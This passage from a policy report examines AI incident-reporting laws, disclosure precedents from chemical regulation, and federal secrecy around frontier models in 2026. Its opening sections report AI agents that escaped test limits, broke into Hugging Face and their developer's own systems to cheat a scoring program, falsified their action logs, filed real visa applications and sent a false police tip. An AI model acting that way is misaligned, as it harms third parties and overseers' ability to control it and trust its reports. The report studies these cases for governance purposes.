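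The companies themselves took months to find some incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real State Department website between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

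No American AI law required any of these announcements. The public learned of the incidents from a victim, journalists and companies that disclosed them voluntarily.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested the breach against the remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer. They divided the definition into three elements, all of which must be present. They wrote in July, a month before some of the facts they lacked came out.

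**Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything or had simply tried every route to the answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. That makes deception much easier to show. But the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the program that would score their test, and OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor.

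The deception must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company.

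The incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because a break-in with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of the disasters in the Act's definition. OpenAI has since made it easier to argue that the breach meets this element. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control is now possible.

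California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

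That answer is a poor one here because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, and evading a developer's control is one of the dangers the Act was written to address. It would be a good answer if thieves had stolen OpenAI's customer list. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, when there was less public evidence of deception. On the facts known since late August, the breach is a borderline case rather than a clear exclusion.

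Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that under this definition, a company has to know whether its model was being deceptive, and how much more dangerous that makes it, before it knows whether to file a report. An incident report should help officials answer those questions. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same problem.

Even a mandatory report would have given the state little more than a date and a short description, and the public would have received nothing at the time.

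### The five-day rule in Europe

The EU Code fits the breach much better, because its five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI, a signatory, found the evidence on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, records that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but it is unclear whether it did so within five days. A late report would have carried little risk, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August.

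European officials were therefore entitled to an account of the breach, with regular updates and eventually a root cause analysis, while California's officials relied on whatever OpenAI chose to tell them. The European public gained nothing directly, since the AI Office must keep such reports confidential. Kara also points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige a company to share the lessons with other developers.

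OpenAI could argue that it did not have to send the AI Office a report on the research model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think the Act therefore does not apply to tests like OpenAI's. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were plainly acting outside the laboratory when they broke into another company's servers, though OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to trials a company plans. The argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market and agents running on it copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

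By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Those investigations could produce the first official decision on what the research exemption covers.

### What voluntary disclosure left out

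On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, took no payment. OpenAI had let them work at its offices for a total of six days and given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

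The investigators accepted limits in return. They looked only at events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and the last days of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. They also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or how it planned to prevent another. Mission Local reports that they could not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

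The excluded dates matter because OpenAI had warnings before the attack. According to its technical report, in late May an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced another alert to the hacking tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and they took the service offline. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's systems began within days.

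OpenAI mentioned none of these warnings in its announcement on 21 July. In August the company admitted that some of them should have prompted an earlier response, and that the managers who handled the July alert had not understood what the agents were doing. It was still reviewing why this had happened.

The table lists some of the questions that Arnold, Llerena and other critics asked, and what OpenAI had answered by the end of August.

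| Question | OpenAI's answer | Did the investigators examine it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To cheat on a test that included tasks they could not solve | Yes |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, from May onwards | No, except for events after 25 June |
| How long did OpenAI take to discover its role? | Until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended | No |
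| When did it tell those affected? | Hugging Face on 20 July; it was still notifying other services on 28 July | No |
| Why did nobody stop the tests sooner? | A partial explanation, with a review still under way | No |
| When would testing resume? | Case by case, under new controls | No |

The outside investigators could check what the models did, but not what OpenAI knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question. A company that voluntarily invites investigators in can reasonably protect its legal position, and there would have been no outside report without OpenAI's cooperation. But the subjects OpenAI excluded were the ones most likely to embarrass it and the ones a regulator would want to examine first.

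### What OpenAI and federal officials proposed

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. He can demand documents that the outside investigators agreed not to seek. He can enforce the reporting rule, OpenAI's safety framework, and the ban on misleading statements. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for compulsory disclosure of hacks like the July breach. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines an incident as serious if a model's conduct could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

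OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it is narrow. It would probably exclude Anthropic's visa applications, because the model used an ordinary public form and took no confidential information. It would probably also exclude the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, because the victim was not a third party. A company that lost control of its models inside its own network might therefore not have to report it.

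*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a different objection. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, argued that monitoring is expensive and could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that it might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that young companies could not absorb such costs. Legislators could avoid much of the problem by limiting the monitoring duty to large developers, as they did with the heaviest duties in SB 53.

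In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing.

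These practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them.

The table applies the rules and proposals to four events. Several answers are matters of judgment because no court or regulator has ruled on them.

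| Event | SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI's proposal | Federal practices (voluntary) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents get forbidden internet access, late May | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, at least as a near miss |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to state officials | Yes, unless research is exempt | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into its own research systems, July | Probably not | Possibly | No | Yes |
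| Anthropic's model files real visa applications, May and August | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

The voluntary practices cover the most, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

### How California is rewriting its rules

On 18 September, Governor Newsom gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on changes to California's AI safety laws (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The agency was to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. It was also to consider independent verification of companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether auditors should work permanently inside the companies' laboratories.

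The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which had defended the existing threshold in August. The recommendations the Governor of California released on 18 November nonetheless call for expanded incident reporting and the safety standards and shutdown powers described earlier. They also call for companies to have independently verified plans for containing a model that becomes dangerous.

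California has not yet changed the definition. On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. He planned to issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

In early September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but it is striking that lawmakers who had written mandatory laws turned to a voluntary agreement within weeks of the breach.

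### A failed law or an unfinished one

Critics can argue that SB 53 failed when it mattered. OpenAI had an unreleased model that could break into other companies, and for about six weeks before the attack it had signs that its agents were evading their limits. Outsiders needed to know both facts, but the Act's incident rule did not cover them. If California had required companies to report any serious loss of control within 15 days, a report on the late-May incident would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

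That report might not have prevented the attack. The Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, and OpenAI's own staff had not yet grasped how serious the problem was. But the company would have had to investigate the incident well enough to describe it to the state, so its managers might have learned of the warnings sooner.

Newsom's office takes a more favourable view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and the state began an update within two months of OpenAI's disclosure. Because the Act was already in place, legislators could summon the office responsible, hear that the breach fell below the threshold, and identify the words that needed changing. Otherwise, they would first have had to decide whether companies should report incidents at all.

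The first reading fits July 2026 better, because SB 53's reporting rule produced none of the information that the public or Hugging Face received. The second reading depends on what legislators do next. To close the gap, they would have to drop the requirement that someone be hurt, cover near misses, and include models in training, testing and internal use. Kara recommends all of these changes, as well as independent investigations of serious cases.

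Under a wider reporting duty, companies might write as little as possible because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report on what failed and what engineers knew would be as useful to someone suing the company as to a regulator. Kara suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. Legislators would need to keep that protection narrow, or a company could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of ignoring its own warnings.

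The other difficulty is that a new definition passed in California in 2027 might not apply until January 2028. Bills there usually take effect the January after they pass, Moses explains, and a bill needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. New York could act faster, because from January 2027 its new office can add reporting duties without waiting for the legislature.

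## How earlier disclosure laws fared against trade secrecy and security fears

Legislators who want to tighten the AI laws can learn from three cases in chemical safety, where the United States has been arguing about company secrets for fifty years. In the first two, involving industrial chemicals and fracking fluid, companies withheld information as trade secrets. In the third, Congress restricted access to chemical plants' accident plans because it feared terrorism.

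### Confidentiality claims for industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) generally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, its planned uses, how many people it might reach and any safety tests the company has. Companies can mark information as confidential. For most of the Act's history, EPA had to protect whatever they marked unless it challenged the claim and won.

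Companies used this freedom heavily. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an EPA estimate that about 95% of these notices contained some information claimed as confidential. Many of the claims were probably fair, since rivals would want to know what a company is about to launch. But EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

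EPA had scrutinized companies' confidentiality claims more closely in the early 1990s. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, published in 1994, reports that EPA reviewed 351 health and safety studies over about nine months and challenged the claims in 77 of them. The companies amended their claims in all 77 cases. One company had tried to hide its name, its plant sites and the chemicals involved, even though it had already given the study to its workers' union.

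These results show that companies often claimed secrecy where they had little right to it, but they can't be used to estimate how many claims were invalid overall, because TSCA protects health and safety studies much less than other information.

*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises the study that EPA commissioned on the problem. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, but the figures come from EPA's own records. In one case, a company reported that a chemical might pose a substantial risk, but hid both the chemical's name and its own. When EPA asked why, the company said it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern", which is a public relations reason and has nothing to do with trade secrets.

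The same records suggest that companies claim secrecy less often when doing so takes more effort. Until 1982, EPA made companies justify their secrecy claims about new chemicals when they filed them, and companies hid the chemical's identity in about 70% of notices. EPA then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the figure was 92%. Companies were also learning during those years that EPA rarely challenged anyone, so the rule change may explain only part of the rise.

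The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 forms under it and made just 23 trade-secret claims. They could withhold only a chemical's identity, had to justify the claim when they made it, needed a senior official to sign it, and faced penalties for lying. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) had none of these conditions at the time.

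The comparison is a little unfair, because a new chemical's identity is more likely to be a real secret than a common pollutant's. But GAO notes that companies were far more likely to claim confidentiality under TSCA even for nearly identical data.

Unjustified secrecy claims also kept information from officials who could have used it. EPA guarded the files as closely as the government guards "secret" national security information, and most other EPA offices did not bother to get the clearances they needed to read them. State officials generally had no access. GAO reported that when Illinois regulators were given some of the data for a study, they used it to identify highly toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans and found companies that might have broken state rules.

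### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote these rules in June 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. Within 90 days, EPA must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of most other claims. EPA takes every fourth submission from the second group, so a company cannot predict which ones officials will read.

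EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information* lists questions a company has to answer, including whether the information has appeared in advertisements or trade publications, whether a competitor could work it out by analysing the product, and exactly how disclosure would cause harm.

By 1 April 2025 EPA had made 10,693 final decisions on companies' confidentiality claims, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved all the claims in 61% of cases, rejected all of them in 28%, and split its decision in 11%. So in about four cases out of ten, companies failed to justify at least part of what they had claimed as confidential, even though they knew an official might check.

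EPA approved claims far more readily at first. Figures through June 2019, reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, show 523 full approvals, 34 split decisions and only five final denials. EPA has since changed how it counts cases, and the mix of claims may also have changed, but requiring an agency to review claims evidently does not ensure that it will review them strictly.

Nor does it guarantee a fast one. On 1 October 2024 EPA had 7,121 cases under review. It closed about 1,400 over the next six months, so most of the 7,121 must have waited far longer than 90 days. (EPA's page for April 2025 gives a backlog of 17,364, but the other totals on that page leave room for only about 7,500.)

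EPA's statistics count decisions rather than filings, so they cannot show whether companies now make fewer secrecy claims. The clearest improvement is that someone outside the company reads the withheld text and can order its release.

The reform also made most secrecy claims expire after ten years, and the first reached that age in June 2026, according to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims*. A company that wants to keep its protection must ask at least 30 days before the claim expires, or EPA may publish the information without further notice. Before 2016, information usually stayed secret until an official found time to challenge the claim. Industry representatives had told GAO in 2005 that they could accept having to renew claims after five years or more.

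California's and New York's AI laws generally require a public reason for each redaction, but not routine review or an expiry date. In this respect, they are closer to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) before its 2016 amendments than after them.

### Trade secrets in fracking fluid

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. People who live nearby want to know which chemicals might reach their drinking water. The main source of this information is FracFocus, an online registry that the oil and gas industry supports. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2011, and 23 states now require companies to use it.

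Most of these states let a company withhold an ingredient as a trade secret. McFeeley (2014) found that most states accepted such claims "without any justification or oversight", and that few ensured doctors and emergency crews could get all the information they might need.

*Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that 83% of filings from 2014 to 2022 withheld at least one ingredient. The share rose from 79.3% to 87.5% over the period.

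| State | Filings, 2014–2022 | Share withholding at least one ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama | 56 | 92.9% |
| Texas | 63,508 | 86.2% |
| Pennsylvania | 6,415 | 72.9% |
| Kansas | 451 | 46.6% |
| California | 2,253 | 0.4% |

These percentages overstate the secrecy, because a filing counts even if the company hid only one ingredient out of thirty. An earlier EPA analysis of more than 39,000 filings found a confidential chemical in 70% of them, but companies had withheld only about a tenth of all the chemicals, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. Underhill and colleagues' figures also imply that, although companies withheld something more often in 2022 than in 2014, the average number of withheld entries per job fell from about 5.4 to about 3.4, leaving aside sand and similar material.

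It is hard to tell whether making companies justify their trade-secret claims would have helped, because Underhill and colleagues did not sort the states by the strictness of their rules, and the gap between Kansas and Alabama could be due more to geology or to which suppliers work there. The law's effect is obvious only in California, which banned companies from withholding chemical identities but left some ways to obtain trade-secret protection. Withholding almost disappeared there, and the eight exceptions were offshore jobs or jobs that began just before the ban.

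The industry also tried changing the format of disclosures. From 2016, FracFocus encouraged companies to list ingredients separately from product names, so that rivals would find it harder to work out a product's recipe. This should have removed much of the reason for secrecy. At first, companies withheld an ingredient in 76% of filings in the new format, compared with 93% in the old one. But by the end of 2018 they were withholding more often in the new format (88%) than in the old one (85%), according to an earlier study that Underhill and colleagues discuss.

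Companies kept withholding ingredients even after they could publish them at much less risk to their recipes, which is the most worrying result for anyone who trusts companies to redact only what they must. Some may have had other secrets to protect. Some well operators did not know what they were using, because they file the form but their suppliers decide what is secret. Habit probably explains part of the withholding too.

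### Worst-case scenarios and the reading rooms

The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of extremely dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the EPA. The plan includes a worst-case scenario. A plant that stores chlorine, for example, must estimate how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. The first plans were due in June 1999, and the law made them public so that communities could discuss the dangers with the companies.

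Security officials worried that once the scenarios were online, anyone in the world could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. In August 1999 Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which restricted access to the scenarios but left the plans' executive summaries open. EPA explained at the time that for the first year the public could get the scenarios only in limited ways, while the government assessed the risks and wrote permanent rules.

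The permanent rule, which EPA and the Justice Department issued in August 2000, was a compromise. The government would keep paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors could read them and take notes, but not photocopy or remove them.

| What a member of the public wants to do | Original law | Rule of August 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the scenarios for plants near home or work | Yes | Yes, in a reading room |
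| Read the scenarios for plants elsewhere | Yes | Up to ten plants a month |
| Find out whether an address is in a danger zone | Yes, from the scenarios | Yes, by asking EPA |
| Copy the scenarios or search them all at once | Yes | No |
| Read a plan's executive summary | Yes | Yes |

The law also required plants to hold a public meeting for residents about their risk management plans by February 2000. FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* called this new requirement a surprise.

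A family living beside a chlorine plant therefore lost little except convenience, but journalists and researchers lost much more. At ten plants a month, one person would need more than eight years to compare a thousand plants, so nobody could easily show which companies ran the greatest risks or whether the industry was getting safer. A terrorist choosing a target would want the same kind of comparison, and no rule could have allowed one use of the database while preventing the other.

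The security argument was serious, and Congress dealt with it more carefully than the AI laws do. It named the sections that would be restricted, kept the rest open and gave the public another way to see the restricted ones. Under SB 53 the company decides what to withhold, and neither that law nor the RAISE Act offers anything like a reading room, where an independent researcher could study a full set of test results without taking a copy.

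But hiding the scenarios did not make the plants safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, written after the attacks of September 2001, found that many plants might still lack adequate safeguards and that many had no federal security rules to follow. Congress had restricted what the public could read about the danger years before it acted to reduce it. Restricting a document is much cheaper than protecting a plant, and for AI companies with weak defences, it will likewise be much cheaper to restrict documents than to protect their models.

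### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical laws mostly deal with stable facts. A chemical keeps the same identity for decades, so EPA can take two years to reject a secrecy claim and still release something useful. An AI safety framework describes a process that companies revise within months, and they replace their models about as quickly. If a regulator took two years to reject a redaction, the public would get a description of the company's discontinued tests on a model it no longer sold. A ten-year expiry date on secrecy claims would be almost worthless in an AI law, which would need one closer to a year.

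Omissions are also harder to detect in a safety framework than on a fracking form. The form has a box for each ingredient, so Underhill and colleagues could count the boxes that companies had filled with "proprietary". If a company simply leaves information out of a framework, as OpenAI did, a count of redactions would miss it because there are no set boxes to fill.

Outsiders can also do more with a chemical's name than with an AI company's test score. A laboratory that knows which chemical to look for can test a river without the company's help, but outsiders usually cannot check a test score without access to the model.

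The smaller volume of material to review favours stricter AI laws. EPA fell behind because it had to review thousands of secrecy claims from a huge industry, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and each publishes a handful of long documents a year. METR's work on Anthropic's reports has shown that outsiders can review redactions one by one. A state office with a few qualified staff could probably read every redaction that the AI laws now allow companies to make without review.

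## Whether published safety frameworks pull against classification

Congress restricted access to the chemical accident plans by passing a law that anyone could read. In 2026 the federal government restricted information about frontier AI mostly without such a law, through a classified testing process, an unpublished rulebook, a letter to one company and private consultation with others. Whether published safety frameworks work against this secrecy depends partly on how much of it comes from legal classification and how much from companies choosing not to disclose information.

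### How far AI information has moved towards state secrecy

By the spring, the federal government was already routinely testing unreleased models. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Companies often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement gives no test results.

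President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

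The federal response to Claude Mythos came ten days after the order. Another US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the guardrails on Anthropic's models and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it cut off every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the requirement entirely, according to Cybersecurity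 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The public heard quickly about that restriction on who could use a model because Anthropic announced it. The White House finished the rules for federal testing by early August but did not publish them, even though the June order does not classify them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the rules covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

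CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the rules were still secret in September. They were still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked for the rules to be released. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues for release on commercial grounds, because the big companies have read the rules while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

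The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted to see "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

On 29 September, however, the President published an accord of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

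### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted internal access to the findings.

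Officials knew before the public did. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to replace their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that officials or companies had briefed his firm on "something" but said he could not yet give all the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm people.

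Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, detailed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. On 30 November the company also disclosed a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

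The obvious explanation for the change is that the July attacks threatened no system in use, whereas the NSA's advisory described the later discoveries as affecting systems "currently in use". Security researchers normally withhold such flaws until defenders have fixed them, so the December silence is weak evidence of a drift towards state secrecy. But the companies departed from ordinary practice by giving no date for publishing their methods and by settling what to reveal with the government that runs the NSA. A mathematical weakness is also harder to repair than a software bug, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, so the reason for silence could last for years.

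A day later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

### Classification and voluntary withholding

Companies have also restricted who can use their models' most dangerous abilities. When OpenAI announced that it would release Astra, it at first limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The table sorts this year's restrictions by who imposed them and their legal form.

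| What is restricted | Who restricted it | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The NSA's cyber benchmark and threshold | The President | Classification |
| The rules for voluntary federal testing | The White House | None; unclassified but unpublished |
| Use of Mythos and Fable in June | The Commerce Department | Export licence, later withdrawn |
| Astra's strongest cyber abilities | OpenAI | Company policy |
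| Details of the cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with officials | Apparently company policy |

Only the NSA's benchmark and threshold are certainly classified. The government may have classified its own analysis of the cryptographic weaknesses, and CAISI or the NSA may hold other classified results. Neither company has suggested that its own findings are classified.

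Anthropic could publish its cryptographic methods at any time, but it would need federal permission if they were classified. State law applies in full to information that a company withholds by choice.

But "voluntary" needs qualification after June, because a company that has watched the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market has a strong reason to agree when officials ask it to wait. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relented on Mythos, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI and GPT-5.6.

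### What the government can keep secret by law

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. Officials must also be able to identify the damage that disclosure could do to national security. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

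The ownership rule keeps most of what an AI company knows from being classified. If Anthropic tests its own model on its own computers and at its own expense, the results belong to Anthropic, however alarming they are. The NSA can classify the results of its own tests of the same model because those belong to the government. Company information can also become open to classification through a defence contract, or when officials give a company classified test questions and the company repeats them in a report.

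This probably explains why officials consulted Anthropic and OpenAI about the cryptographic weaknesses instead of ordering them to keep quiet. The companies had found the weaknesses themselves. The Supreme Court has also made it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, most famously in 1971, when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

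The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further for nuclear weapons. It treats data on their design, manufacture and use, and on the production of the material for them, as Restricted Data, regardless of who created the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. An AI company that tested whether its model could help design a warhead might therefore produce Restricted Data without any government involvement.

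Courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to classify private ideas under the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article. For safety frameworks, the Act matters mainly to tests of a model's nuclear weapons capabilities, and it would not cover tests of hacking ability or tests involving a biological virus.

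Under a 1951 law, the patent office can issue an invention secrecy order, which requires an inventor to keep a patent application secret, if a defence or intelligence agency believes that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year and is renewable. Officials have used this power against cryptographers. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, received an order for a cipher device, but the government withdrew it after protests. An AI company can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and companies that rely on trade secrecy have little reason to apply.

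**Export controls.** The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner in the United States. The Mythos letter stretched this power. Mayer Brown describes three steps as new: treating a model itself as controlled technology, treating remote access to it as an export, and using rules aimed at foreign military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power.

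An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement soon afterwards, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Export rules generally stop applying to unclassified technology once someone has published it without restriction. A company might need a licence to email a description of its cyber tests privately to a foreign engineer, but it can post the same description online for anyone in the world to read. Publishing information in a safety framework can therefore remove it from government control, at least under export rules.

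### Publication as a barrier to classification

On the hopeful view, disclosure laws make it harder for the federal government to impose secrecy on frontier AI. Officials cannot easily classify what a company has already published on its website. A published commitment also gives California's Attorney General grounds to investigate that do not depend on federal consent. And once officials in California, New York and the European Union all know something about a company's models, no single government can decide what happens to that knowledge.

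Few people have made this exact argument. Ziosi and colleagues come closest in the Carnegie report, where they suggest that California's experience with SB 53 could inform federal policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes improvements to the June order, objects to accepting powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Both want more evidence made public, but neither has shown that a state law can keep it public against the federal government's wishes.

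Published safety frameworks can counteract classification only if they cover material the government would otherwise want to classify. The government is unlikely to want to classify OpenAI's promise to use multi-factor authentication, for example.

### Procedures in public, capabilities in secret

Another view is that publication and classification can both increase, because a framework describes how a company decides whether a model is dangerous, while the government classifies what a particular model can do and how it does it.

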